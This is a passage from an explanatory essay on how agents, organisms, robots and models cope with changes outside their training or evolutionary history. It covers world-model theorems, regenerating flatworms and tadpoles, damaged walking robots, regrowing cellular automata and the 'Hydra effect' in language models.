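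Even perfect bets show only which outcome is more likely, since probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8 call for the same bet. Nayebi shows that an investigator can recover the probability itself by offering the agent lotteries with known odds and seeing which ones it prefers to the bet. This is much like varying q in the cleaner example.

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider agents that nobody tells about the shift. Suppose two buildings look the same from the end of a corridor, but the charger is to the left in one and to the right in the other. A robot that does well in both must remember something from earlier in the journey that tells them apart. If it always reaches this point, a wrong turn costs ten points and its average shortfall is at most one point, then its memory states in the two buildings must differ by at least 0.8 on a scale where 0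 means identical and 1 means no overlap. (This ignores any discount for later rewards.)

The robot could meet this requirement by remembering a single word, "left" or "right", without a full model of either building. To show that memory contains an approximate model of what actions do, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the agent can use its memory to predict how well it would do on a rich set of additional goals.

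### How wide must the tests be?

The set of shifts in the 2024 theorem is very large. A variable with two values has four possible local interventions: leave it alone, swap its values, or fix it at either one. An environment with ten such variables has 4¹⁰ combinations, more than a million, not counting mixtures. No robot or animal has passed such a test. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to fewer shifts to still require some causal knowledge, but less, which seems reasonable. The 2025 theorem is less demanding because its proof uses only a small subset of the possible goals.

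Success at one goal in one environment is weak evidence of a world model. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) reports that the best policy for a single reward contains n log m bits of information about the environment, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions. For 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full description of the environment may require 1,900 separate probabilities.

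What a system must know therefore depends on which distinctions the tests require it to make. Nayebi states that no theorem can guarantee that an agent will distinguish internal states that its goals never test. For example, a robot that copes with a hundred kinds of wet floor may know nothing about wheels.

Feedback controllers handle countless disturbances without a causal model. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the same correction works for all of those disturbances and the controller doesn't need to distinguish between them. Swapped motor cables require the opposite correction, so the controller fails. A system can eventually reach its goal with very little knowledge if it survives the search. The homeostat, for example, can recover even from a reversed connection, but only after a series of failures. Its regret is high until it finds a workable setting, so it doesn't meet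 the theorems' standard for success without practice.

The range of conditions in training matters as well. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared 1,240 trained models. Stronger interventions led to more accurate predictions. Once the researchers controlled for intervention strength, the quality of the causal diagram a model recovered made no further difference. Models without a diagram did equally well on the same amount of data. A diagram did help when agents could see only part of their environment or faced new layouts, but using a wrong diagram gave worse results than using none.

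### Having a model and using it

The theorems show that the agent's policy contains a model, which an investigator could reconstruct from the agent's choices. They do not show that the agent uses this model to plan its actions, a limit that Richens and colleagues acknowledge.

The robot could store the best driving mode for every possible shift, like the noughts-and-crosses program with its prepared table of moves. An investigator could vary q, find where the robot switches modes and reconstruct the whole causal model, even though the robot would only be looking up answers.

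Researchers have to look inside a system to find out whether it uses a model. Richens and Everitt discuss an experiment with a language model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the network's activations. When they altered it, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board, even for positions outside the training distribution. So the network was using the representation, although a representation of the board's state is less than a full model of what follows from each action.

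Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence can be circular, because a researcher who assumes that the network will respond sensibly to such changes has already assumed something close to a causal model. The objection is weaker when researchers observe the response, as in the Othello work. Examining a system's internals can also reveal knowledge that is not apparent from its behaviour. A robot with an accurate map but a faulty planner would do badly on many goals, and an investigator who saw only its choices might wrongly conclude that it had no map.

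## When a living body's own parts change

Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred. A newt embryo with five sets of chromosomes instead of two is not given that information, but it still has to build a kidney and a brain from cells that are much larger than usual.

Biologists have been altering living bodies in ways like this for about a century. Some of the animals did very well, but others kept making the same mistake even though they could see the evidence of it.

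### Fewer, larger cells

In the 1930s and 1940s, the embryologist Gerhard Fankhauser compared salamanders and newts that had different numbers of chromosome sets. More sets make larger cells, but the animals stay about the same size. *What determines cell size?* describes what Fankhauser saw in the developing kidney tubule. In ordinary animals, which have two sets, five or six column-shaped cells surround the tube. In an animal with five sets, two flattened, curved cells surround a tube of much the same diameter. In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin mention a more extreme case, structures made from a single giant cell.

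Brains show a similar pattern. *Ploidy and neuron size impact nervous system development and function in Xenopus* (2026) compares ordinary tadpoles of the clawed frog *Xenopus laevis* with tadpoles that have 50% more chromosomes. The tadpoles with extra chromosomes had larger neurons but far fewer brain cells. Their brains were only slightly bigger than normal, and the forebrain, midbrain and hindbrain were in the usual proportions.

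One explanation requires very little problem-solving. *Recounting the history of polyploid research in D. melanogaster* points to Lewis Wolpert's theory that chemical signals mark out each part of the body. In the simplest case, a signal spreads from a source and fades with distance x:

C(x) = C₀ · e^(−x/λ)

C₀ is the concentration at the source, and λ is the distance over which the concentration falls to about 37 per cent. If a structure ends where the concentration drops to a threshold θ, its length is λ · ln(C₀/θ). Cell size does not appear in this formula, so the length can stay the same when cell size changes, without any cell having to detect that anything is unusual. If λ is 100 micrometres and θ is an eighth of C₀, the structure is 208 micrometres long, enough for about 21 cells of 10 micrometres or 10 cells of 20.

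A gradient explains the constant length better than it explains the curved cells of the tubule. To explain the cells' shape, *What determines cell size?* suggests that some mechanism senses a cell's size and adjusts its shape. Nematode worms are an exception to Fankhauser's rule. Their cells divide according to a fixed plan, so the worms can't make up for larger cells by having fewer of them.

Extra chromosome sets may not be entirely new to amphibians either. Newts with three sets occasionally arise spontaneously, and *Xenopus laevis* descends from ancestors that doubled their chromosomes. Having five sets is probably a larger version of a change that already occurs, which makes this a case of extrapolation.

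### Faces that move back into place

Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Michael Levin (2012) disturbed the development of *Xenopus* embryos so that the tadpoles had misshapen faces. They followed the tadpoles for several months, marked landmarks on each face, and compared the shapes statistically with those of normal tadpoles. The jaws and gill arches moved towards their normal shapes and positions along paths they don't normally take.

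The unusual paths are the most interesting result. A jaw that started one millimetre too far to the left and made only its normal movements would still be one millimetre off at the end. Vandenberg and colleagues suggested that facial structures measure their position relative to nearby organs and adjust it, which would be a form of negative feedback.

Hartl, Risi and Levin (2024), in *Evolutionary Implications of Self-Assembling Cybernetic Materials with Collective Problem-Solving Intelligence*, describe this as scrambled tadpole faces reorganising into normal frog faces. That goes further than the 2012 measurements, which were of tadpoles and were clearest for jaws and gill arches. Some defects also persist. *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles* (2025) examines such cases and notes that the earlier work left unclear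 how a tadpole detects a defect and what starts the remodelling. Small developmental errors are common in nature, so tadpoles may have inherited a way of correcting them, and the displacement was more unusual in its size than in the type of problem it posed.

### Eyes on the tail

Douglas Blackiston and Levin (2013) removed tadpoles' own eyes and grafted an eye from another embryo onto the tail. Some of the nerves from the grafted eyes grew to the spinal cord and others towards the stomach, but none reached the brain.

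The tadpoles then had to learn to avoid red light. *A Second-Generation Device for Automated Training and Quantitative Behavior Analyses* describes an earlier version of the task. Half of the dish was lit red and half blue, and the tadpole received a 1.2-milliamp shock whenever it was in the red half. The lights rotated a quarter-turn every ten minutes, so a tadpole could not escape the shocks by staying in one place.

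Just over 19 per cent of the tadpoles whose new eyes had connected to the spinal cord learned the task. Neither eyeless tadpoles nor tadpoles that received no shocks learned it. The eyeless group is an essential control because tadpoles can respond to light without eyes. In *Albino Xenopus laevis tadpoles prefer dark environments compared to wild type*, albino tadpoles still preferred the dark after researchers cut their optic nerves or removed the pineal gland, another light-sensitive organ.

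In a 2017 follow-up, *Serotonergic stimulation induces nerve growth and promotes visual learning*, researchers used a drug that acts on serotonin receptors to make the grafted eyes grow more nerve fibres. Between the first and last training sessions, the number of shocks halved among the treated tadpoles that learned the task and stayed the same among those that didn't. Part of this difference arises because the researchers grouped the tadpoles by whether they had learned.

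The eye's position was outside these tadpoles' history, but the spinal cord already carries other sensations from the tail to the brain. The task required only that red light produce a different signal from blue, and the tadpole could then link that signal to the shock by ordinary learning. Success therefore doesn't show whether the tadpole saw anything like an image. Most of the tadpoles with spinal connections also failed, so the ability varies greatly among altered animals.

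### A gene under the wrong switch

Yeast cells need the amino acid histidine, and they use a gene called *HIS3* to make it. Shay Stern, Tali Dror and colleagues (2007) worked with a strain whose only working copy of this gene was controlled by the switch that normally turns on the genes for digesting the sugar galactose. Glucose turns this switch off. Ordinary yeast can move from galactose to glucose without trouble, but in the altered strain glucose shut down a gene the cells needed to grow.

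The researchers grew the strain on galactose without histidine, then switched the sugar to glucose. Growth faltered, but the population recovered within days. Work by the same group indicated that too many cells had adapted too quickly for the recovery to have come from a few mutants taking over.

Gene activity changed across a large part of the genome. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the population recovered again, but many genes changed in the opposite direction from the first time. If yeast had a stored response to this problem, the two runs should have been much more alike. The differences suggest instead that the cells varied their gene activity widely and kept to states that allowed growth, much as Ashby's homeostat did with its switches. Many of the changes may have had nothing to do with the recovery.

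### Flatworms in barium

Flatworms that grow new heads in barium are the most widely cited case. In *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria* (2019), Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues put *Dugesia japonica* worms in a 1-millimolar solution of barium chloride. According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, about 83 per cent of the worms lost their heads within 72 hours. A bud of new tissue appeared after about 15 days, and by day 37 the worms had complete heads that tolerated barium.

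The tolerance was temporary. After the worms had spent 30 days in fresh water, a second dose of barium destroyed their new heads within 24 hours, so they had not acquired a permanent genetic change.

To find out how the new heads differed, the researchers measured the worms' gene activity. The data record for *Regenerative adaptation to electrochemical perturbation in planaria* lists three samples of 25 worms for each condition. The comparison groups were untreated worms and worms that had not been fed for 35 days. About 2,700 of the 138,026 gene transcripts (about 1.98 per cent) differed at least twofold in activity, though Fields and Levin call this a handful.

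Drug tests gave some evidence of cause and effect. Blocking calcium or chloride channels prevented the original heads from degenerating. A gene for another ion channel, TRPMα, was newly active in the tolerant heads, and drugs that inhibit this family of channels removed the tolerance.

This is arguably OOD generalisation because the worms' ancestors are unlikely to have faced anything like the experiment's dose of barium. Rivers contain traces of barium, but usually less than a thousandth of that dose. The size of the search also supports the argument, since Chis-Ciure and Levin calculate that the worms found their solution about 10²¹ times faster than blind search would have (K ≈ 21).

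The 2019 study compared new, barium-tolerant heads with the old heads of other worms, so some of the 2,700 differences may have come from regrowth rather than barium. Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026) added a control for regrowth in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*. They kept 50 worms singly in barium and 35 singly in water. Some of the worms in water split in two, as this species does naturally, and the tail pieces grew into whole worms. After 23 days, the researchers sequenced RNA from 12 worms that had regrown their heads in barium, six that had regrown from tails in water, and six intact worms.

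| Compared with intact worms | Genes with different activity |
|---|---|
| Regrown from a tail in water | 1,853 of 39,708 |
| Regrown head in barium | 132 of 39,721 |
| In both lists | 42 |

90 genes differed only in the barium worms. Several of them affect the flow of chloride, sodium or hydrogen ions. Others belong to the immune system and may have changed in response to bacteria feeding on the dead heads.

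Surprisingly, the barium worms resembled intact worms more closely than the tail worms did. Kapsetaki and colleagues suggest that the barium worms may not have switched on regeneration genes that a new head doesn't need, or may have switched them on when no samples were taken. A simpler possibility is that a tail piece has to rebuild most of a body. The figure of 132 cannot be compared directly with the earlier 2,700, because the new study used whole worms, in which changes confined to the head are harder to detect.

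### Was the remedy new?

Fields and Levin themselves suggest the rival explanation, that the cells responded to a change in voltage rather than to barium itself. Barium *depolarises* cells, which means it reduces the voltage across their membranes. Many other things do this too, including potassium leaking from damaged tissue, and one set of gene changes could deal with all of them.

Other organisms do have general responses of this kind. *Repeated applications of high potassium elicit long-term changes in a motor circuit* describes nerve cells that drive a rhythm in a crab's stomach. They fall silent when researchers raise the potassium level around them, then recover. *Long term adaptation of Ca2 dependent behaviour* reports that the single-celled *Paramecium* also adapts to a rise in the surrounding potassium. It slowly adjusts the flow of ions through its membrane until its voltage is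 nearly back to normal. It then needs the extra potassium, and when it is returned to ordinary water, it no longer swims backwards from harmful chemicals.

In *Persistent adaptation through dual-timescale regulation of ion channel properties*, Mondal, Calabrese and Marder (2026) use a computer model to show how neurons could recover in this way. In the model, a neuron restores normal activity by quickly shifting the voltage at which its ion channels open. It also slowly changes the number of channels, which preserves a trace of the disturbance and speeds up the next recovery. The flatworms showed no such lasting benefit after a month in fresh water, so their mechanism may differ in detail.

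The 2026 flatworm data fit the rival explanation fairly well. Ten of the 12 barium worms had similar patterns of gene activity, and the other two formed a second group too small to say much about. Only two transcripts differed consistently between worms that regrew their heads in isolation and worms that did so in groups of 30. Kapsetaki and colleagues conclude that a successful response may be "intrinsically encoded". If each worm had searched for its own solution, the results would probably have varied more, as they did in the yeast.

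But this is not decisive, because the worms were clones and an efficient search could lead all of them to the same solution if there are few good ones. The researchers sequenced only worms that had fully regrown, although some had died in barium, so nobody knows what gene changes the unsuccessful worms made.

On either explanation the poison itself was new to the worms. What is in dispute is whether the remedy was new too.

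A *cross-tolerance* experiment would help to settle whether the response is general or specific to barium. Researchers could use a voltage-sensitive dye to find a dose of potassium that depolarises worms' heads as much as barium does. They would adapt one group of worms to each substance, then move each group to the other. If the response is general, the two groups should change the expression of many of the same genes as they adapt, and the worms adapted to potassium should keep their heads when moved to barium. If it is specific to barium, those worms should lose their heads.

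A second experiment could block the usual remedy by inhibiting TRPM channels, which the tolerant heads depend on, from the first day in barium. Worms with only one stored response should then fail to grow a tolerant head, while worms that can search for another should sometimes grow one through other gene changes. A group given the inhibitor but no barium would show whether the inhibitor itself prevents regrowth. Sequencing kills the worm, so researchers would have to sample different worms every few days to see whether cells made other gene changes and then reversed them. If every worm failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because there might be no other remedy to find.

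### When the old response makes things worse

In *Darwin's agential materials*, Levin (2023) argues that evolution produces general-purpose problem-solvers that "inevitably" succeed in some entirely new circumstances. But many altered animals fail, and sometimes their own corrections contribute to the failure.

In *Ectopic sodium channel expression decreases excitability of Drosophila Kenyon cells* (2025), researchers gave a bacterial sodium channel to the neurons that store memories of smells in fruit flies. This channel had made neurons more excitable in other animals, but the flies' neurons became less excitable, and the flies could no longer learn to avoid a smell. The neurons had reduced their own sodium channels in the region where nerve impulses start, which suggests that they were compensating for the extra sodium. The compensation restored some of the cells' calcium signals after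 four days if the foreign channel first appeared in adulthood, but not if the neurons had it throughout development.

In the 1940s, Roger Sperry cut the optic nerves of frogs and rotated their eyes by 180 degrees. The nerves grew back and the frogs could see again, but they struck in the opposite direction from their prey. If a fly was above them, they lunged at the ground. They did not learn to correct their strikes. In other frogs, Sperry cut the nerve but left the eye in its normal position. These frogs recovered their normal aim, so cutting the nerve did not by itself cause the error.

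Sperry concluded that each nerve fibre had grown back to its original place in the brain despite severe damage. But with the eye upside down, the restored connections made the frog strike in the wrong direction every time. The tadpoles with eyes on their tails had an easier task in this respect, because they only had to learn what a signal meant, whereas the frog's strike depends on a ready-made map from each point on the retina to a movement.

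Eckhard Hess reported a similar failure in chicks in 1956. The chicks hatched in darkness and wore hoods fitted with prisms that shifted their view about seven degrees to one side. They pecked at a brass nail set in soft clay, which recorded where each peck landed. Other chicks wore flat lenses that shifted nothing. At one day old, both groups' pecks were loosely scattered, and by about four days they were tightly clustered. The cluster was centred on the nail for the chicks with flat lenses but was still off to one side for those with prisms.

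The pecks of the chicks wearing prisms had become more tightly clustered, but they were still centred just as far from the target. Hess took this as evidence that the direction of a chick's peck is innate. That claim was too strong, because P. J. Rossi reported in 1968 that newly hatched chicks did adapt to sideways-shifting prisms, and then erred in the opposite direction when the prisms came off. Hess's result is therefore better evidence of what chicks learn in a few days of ordinary pecking than of the limits of what they can learn. By comparison, people wearing such prisms usually correct their reaching within minutes.

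### Remapping a monkey's cursor

The frog and chick experiments don't show what kept the animals from adjusting. Patrick Sadtler, Kristin Quick and colleagues (2014) studied this question in monkeys with a *brain-computer interface*, a device that turns recorded brain activity into cursor movements. They used electrodes to record about 90 signals from the motor cortex of each of two rhesus monkeys, and rewarded the monkeys for moving the cursor to targets on a screen.

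Neurons in the same network do not vary independently. The researchers found that about ten patterns of shared variation summarised the activity well, and they called the range of activity these patterns can produce the *intrinsic manifold*. To see why it matters, suppose there are only two neurons, whose firing rates, a and b, always rise and fall together, so that a = b. Suppose also that the cursor's speed depends on a + b.

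- The researchers reverse the mapping, so that activity that used to speed the cursor up now slows it down. The monkey can still produce every speed with patterns it already has. It only has to use them for different purposes.
- The researchers make the speed depend on a − b. Since the two rates are always equal, the cursor doesn't move at all until the monkey learns to fire one neuron without the other.

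The first kind of change lies within the manifold and the second outside it. Each day, the monkeys began with a mapping they found easy. The researchers then switched to a new mapping of one kind or the other, chosen so that both kinds would be about equally difficult at first. Within hours, the monkeys usually regained much of their skill when the new mapping was inside the manifold, but they improved little or not at all when it was outside.

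Matthew Golub and colleagues (2018) later found that the monkeys' quick learning consisted largely of reassigning existing activity patterns to different movements. This is flexibility in a strict sense, because the monkeys already had the patterns they needed. Only the pairings of patterns with movements were new to them.

Monkeys could learn the other mappings with longer training. When Emily Oby and colleagues (2019) introduced the change in small steps over several days, new patterns of activity appeared. Brie Linkenhoker and Eric Knudsen (2002) reported that adult barn owls also benefit from small steps, adjusting their hearing to match a prism-shifted view much better when the shift increased gradually than when it came all at once.

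In 2025 Oby and colleagues reported a further limit, on the order of the patterns. As a monkey moves the cursor from one target to another, its brain activity passes through a typical sequence. The researchers asked monkeys to reverse the sequence or depart from it in other ways. The monkeys could not, even though feedback on the screen showed them what was required and they would be rewarded for success.

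### Where the error has to go

The frogs, chicks and monkeys all kept their goals, could see their mistakes, and had hunger or rewards as a reason to do better. But their mistakes couldn't change the part that needed changing, at least in the time available. A frog's missed strikes don't move its nerve fibres. A monkey's missed targets can quickly change which pattern it uses, but they create new patterns only over days.

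Ashby's homeostat recovered from a reversed connection because errors triggered changes in its connections. The frog had a similar fault and was far more complex, but it could not correct its wiring that way. In the successful cases, the parts that had to change were ones the body already adjusts: the shape and number of a newt's cells, the position of a tadpole's jaw, and the activity of genes in yeast and flatworms.

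This explanation is easy to apply after the fact, by labelling whatever changed as adjustable and whatever didn't as fixed. Sadtler and colleagues avoided this by measuring the monkeys' activity patterns first and using them to predict which mappings would be hard to learn. Nobody has yet made a comparable prediction for a flatworm, which would require listing the gene changes available to its cells and then choosing a poison that none of them would counteract.

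## When a machine's own parts change

Engineers have an advantage over biologists because they can list a robot's abilities before they damage it, and they know, at least roughly, which kinds of damage it encountered in training. Most of their experiments use walking robots, since a broken leg changes the effect of almost every command.

Researchers have tried three main approaches to handling changes in a robot's parts. The robot can work out its new shape and plan again, search through gaits stored in advance, or let a trained network adjust to the effects of the robot's last few movements.

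### Working out its own shape

Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, described a four-legged robot that had to infer how its own parts fitted together. It worked roughly like this:

1. The robot makes an arbitrary movement and records how its body tilts.
2. A computer generates a set of simulated bodies that could explain the readings. According to Scientific American, there were 15 at a time.
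3. The computer looks for a movement about which these bodies disagree, and the robot makes that movement.
4. The computer drops the bodies that predicted the wrong tilt, makes variations of those that predicted well, and goes back to step 3.
5. After several rounds, it takes the best body, works out in simulation how that body could move forward, and sends the same commands to the real robot.

The third step saves a lot of time. If all 15 bodies predict a tilt to the left and the robot tilts left, that result rules out none of them, but if eight predict left and seven predict right, either result rules out about half.

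The intact robot moved by throwing its body forward, rather like an inchworm. After Bongard cut off one of its limbs, it hobbled instead. National Geographic's *Robo-starfish learns about itself and adapts to injuries* explains that the robot repeats the whole process whenever its sensor readings don't match its self-model, so it doesn't need to practise with damage beforehand.

A camera can supply much richer data than tilt sensors. In *Teaching robots to build simulations of themselves*, Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Hod Lipson (2025) trained a self-model on short videos of a robot moving. The model predicts where the robot's body will be for given motor positions, so the robot can use it to plan. The robot can detect damage when the video doesn't match the prediction, and then correct the model.

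Both robots depend on sensors that still work and on a model that can represent what went wrong. If the simulator cannot represent a joint that sticks only when warm, the search will settle on some other body, and the plan will suit that body rather than the real one. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) object that self-diagnosis needs expensive sensors and often gives the wrong answer, citing the 2006 robot as an example.

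### Thirteen thousand ways to walk

Cully's team skipped the diagnosis. Their six-legged robot doesn't need to know which leg is broken, only which gaits still work.

Each gait had 36 settings, each with 21 possible values, so there were more than 10⁴⁷ possible gaits. To make the search manageable, the researchers sorted gaits by how much of the time each leg spent on the ground. Rounding each leg's share to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent gave 15,625 types of gait.

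A computer then searched for the fastest gait of each type, using a simulation of the undamaged robot. It began with 400 random gaits, then repeatedly picked a stored gait, changed a few settings at random and simulated the result. It kept the new gait if it had none of that type yet, or only a slower one. After 40 million simulations, which took about two weeks, it had a map of about 13,000 gaits with a predicted speed for each.

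When the real robot slows down, it tries gaits from the map for five seconds each. A bad result lowers the predicted speed of similar gaits as well as the one it tried. After the first trial, the new prediction for any gait is

new prediction = old prediction − w × (predicted speed of the tried gait − its measured speed)

The weight w depends on the distance d between the two gaits, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their six ground-contact shares. Apart from a tiny allowance for measurement noise,

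w = (1 + √5·d/ρ + 5d²/3ρ²) · e^(−√5·d/ρ)

The constant ρ determines how far the result of one trial spreads to other gaits, and Cully and colleagues set it to 0.4. The weight is 1 for the tried gait and falls towards 0 for very different gaits.

Suppose the robot has lost its middle left leg. The map's fastest gait, A, is predicted to reach 0.40 metres per second, but the robot reaches only 0.05. Gait B differs from A by 0.25 in one leg. Gait C keeps the missing leg off the ground and shifts the load to others, so four legs differ from A by 0.5 each and the distance d from A is 1.

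| Gait | Distance from A | Old prediction (m/s) | Weight | New prediction (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| C | 1 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

B looked like the second-best choice before the trial, but now C looks far better. The robot also gives a small bonus to gaits whose speed is still uncertain, about 0.03 for B and 0.05 for C, so it tries C next. It stops searching once a gait it has tried reaches 90 per cent of the best remaining prediction. It would therefore stop if C reached 0.30 metres per second and no gait on the updated map had a prediction above 0.32. Choosing each trial from a running estimate of results and their uncertainties is called *Bayesian optimisation*.

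Cully and colleagues shortened one of the real robot's legs, cut power to it or removed it, and in another test removed two legs. With a standard gait, the damaged robot walked at no more than 0.05 metres per second. After the search, its median speed was between 0.17 and 0.24 metres per second, depending on the damage. The search took a median of eight trials and 66 seconds, though one in twenty took longer than 134 seconds. In simulation, the same kind of search found no working gaits when it searched the 36 settings directly, without the map.

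The simulated robot was always intact, so the map included none of this damage. But it contained gaits that hardly use a particular leg, and one of these may suit a robot that has lost that leg. The robot therefore succeeded OOD, although it did so through flexibility, reusing gaits already in the map much as the monkeys with remapped cursors reassigned activity patterns they already had.

The method fails if the map contains no suitable behaviour. In tests with 14 kinds of damage, a robotic arm always reached its target for 12 of them. For the other two, it succeeded only 60 and 80 per cent of the time, because the movements it needed were not in the map. The robot also has to survive its failed trials, and it could fall if it stumbled for a minute on a staircase.

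### Adjusting within a second

A trained network can react much faster. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea behind Rapid Motor Adaptation (2021) to damaged joints. One network estimates how far each joint can still turn and how much the body weighs from the last 0.4 seconds of commands and movements. A second network uses these estimates to control the legs.

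The researchers tested a 15.7-kilogram four-legged robot ten times in each condition, with and without the estimates:

| Change | Successes with estimates | Successes without |
|---|---|---|
| Front right leg limited to 30% of its range | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Front right leg limited to 10% of its range | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 2.5 kg load | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 5 kg load | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

With one leg restricted, the robot used that leg as a crutch and swung the others around it. Training had included restricted joints and added loads over ranges that covered all four tests, so these results show interpolation. The robot still failed seven times in ten with the most restricted leg, so even damage covered in training can be hard to handle.

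Many recent methods train robots on the faults that engineers expect, as *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) notes. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) trains a 68-kilogram robot to keep walking when a joint loses power. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) covers even the failure of both hind legs, which forces the robot to drag its body. This approach is sensible because joints are known to fail, but engineers can't list every change in advance. *SHOES* (2026) reports that putting shoes on a robot made its trained walking worse, especially backwards.

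### Damage that training left out

In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) took the opposite approach and trained one network on about 100,000 different simulated robots, with two or four legs and with or without wheels. The network gets no description of the body it controls. Its memory holds up to about 18 seconds of movement, including earlier falls, and only this memory changes after training. The Adaptive Agent, AdA, learned new tasks in the same way.

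In simulation, LocoFormer controlled ten commercial and research robots that it had not trained on. The robots covered 96 per cent of the distance to their goals on average, compared with 99 per cent for networks trained on each robot separately. With a network that was given each robot's body plan but had a much shorter memory, they covered 78 per cent. The difference was greatest for a two-legged robot without ankles, which covered 7 per cent of the distance with the short-memory network and 87 per cent with LocoFormer. Five seconds of practice raised LocoFormer's result to 96 per cent.

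Liu and colleagues then altered real robots in ways that training had left out:

- They locked one knee of a four-legged robot. It tipped forwards at first, but after two or three seconds it shifted its weight back and walked on the other three legs. Training had included no three-legged robots.
- They fitted a robot with stilts, which made its legs longer relative to its body than any in training. It took a few unsteady steps and then walked.
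- They cut off a robot's lower legs. It stepped on the spot for seven or eight seconds, then began to swing its thighs much more widely and moved forward.

The last case is the most impressive, because the robot had to change its movements greatly and no one had prepared a gait for it. A locked knee may be less different from the network's training than it sounds, since training varied the range of the joints widely. Liu and colleagues, who work for the robotics company Skild AI, give no success rates for these damage tests, so the tests show that such recoveries can happen but not how often.

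In *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025) built a robot from five modules, each with its own motor, battery and sensors. They trained a controller on four versions of the robot: intact, without one limb, without both hind limbs, and reduced to a single module. The controller received no information about the damage and kept sending commands to detached modules. When the researchers removed limbs from the real robot at new cutting points, it travelled farther with this controller than with its original one. This was a milder kind of novelty, because the number of missing limbs was familiar from training and only the place of the cut was new. The hardware also helped, because a single surviving module can still move.

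A controller can also take a description of its body as input. *PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained one network on simulated robots with two, three and four legs, and gave it a description of each robot's joints and weights. On a 50-metre outdoor course, real robots walking on three legs succeeded in all 20 trials when training had included a similar three-legged version. With a three-legged version left out of training, they succeeded in seven of ten trials, and failed when a foot caught on a branch or a raised edge. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that performance gets worse when the body's layout is very different from those in training. A robot that breaks down with nobody nearby would also need some way to detect what had changed and update its description.

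Another way to prepare a system for unknown damage is to make it learn the effects of its own commands as it runs. Zeng, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Moving Forward by Moving Backward*, trained a simulated robot that starts each run with no information about what its movement commands do. It has to try a command, compare the camera images from before and after, and store the effect. The researchers changed the length of each step and the angle of each turn only slightly in training, but in the tests they made larger changes or disabled some commands completely. The robot quickly learned to avoid disabled commands, although it had not encountered any in training.

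A robot like this has little to unlearn if a mechanic swaps its motor cables. Sperry's frogs with rotated eyes had the opposite problem, because their wiring was already set. The drawback is that the robot must use its first few moves to gather information that a conventional robot starts with.

### Patterns that regrow

These robots have to work around a missing part, but a *cellular automaton* can sometimes replace one. This is a grid of simulated cells in which every cell repeatedly updates its state by the same rule, based only on its own state and those of its neighbours. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues (2020) used a small neural network as the rule and trained it to grow a picture, such as a lizard, from a single cell, even though no cell has a copy of the picture.

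The training had three stages:

1. The researchers let the pattern grow for between 64 and 96 steps, compared it with the target picture and adjusted the network to reduce the difference. Many of the resulting patterns looked right at that point, but later decayed or grew out of control.
2. They put finished patterns back into training as starting points, so that the network also had to keep a picture stable once it had grown.
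3. They erased circular patches from some of the finished patterns before putting them back, so the network had to learn to fill the gaps.

After the second stage, the networks had not yet trained on damage, but their patterns still partly regrew when the researchers erased sections of them. After the third stage, the patterns regrew much more reliably.

The partial regrowth makes sense because growing a lizard from one cell already involves filling in what is missing, and a pattern with a hole in it may resemble a half-grown one. Under Flint's definition, the finished picture is a target set, and training on damage widens its basin of attraction.

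*Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues, 2024) describes a computer search for patterns that both move and hold together. Earlier patterns of this kind, mostly found by hand, usually fell apart in collisions. The researchers searched for rules and starting states that would bring a pattern to a chosen place despite randomly placed obstacles. The patterns they found also survived disturbances that were not part of the search, including direct damage to their structure, collisions with other patterns and changes of scale.

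These patterns score well on persistence and plasticity, but a ball in a bowl also scores well on both. The patterns grow and repair themselves by the same rule, so their regrowth after a new kind of damage resembles the hedgehog's success against the zoo animal.

A harder test than removing the lizard's tail would be to add a second one. To restore the original shape, the system would have to remove healthy cells, which a rule that only fills gaps would not do. Success would show that the system can return to its target from a wider range of states, but not that it can find another way to get there when its usual rule fails.

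### When a language model loses a layer

A language model computes its next word in a series of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines a score for every possible next word. If a layer adds four points to the correct word's score, removing the layer ought to lower that score by four points.

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath, Matthew Rahtz and colleagues removed the contribution of one attention layer, which brings in information from earlier words, from a language model. The score of the model's leading word often fell by less than that layer had contributed, because a later attention layer made up part of the difference. Some of the last layers, which normally lower that score, also lowered it less than before. The researchers named the effect after the mythical monster that grew new heads. It appeared even in a model trained without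 *dropout*, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, so the model hadn't practised working with parts missing.

This kind of compensation can result from simple arithmetic. Suppose the early layers give the correct word ten points, and a late layer always subtracts 30 per cent of the leading word's score, leaving it with seven. If someone removes an early layer that contributed four points, the word has six, and the late layer subtracts 1.8 instead of 3. The final score is 4.2, a loss of 2.8 points instead of 4. The model appears to have repaired 30 per cent of the damage, although every remaining part follows the same rule as before.

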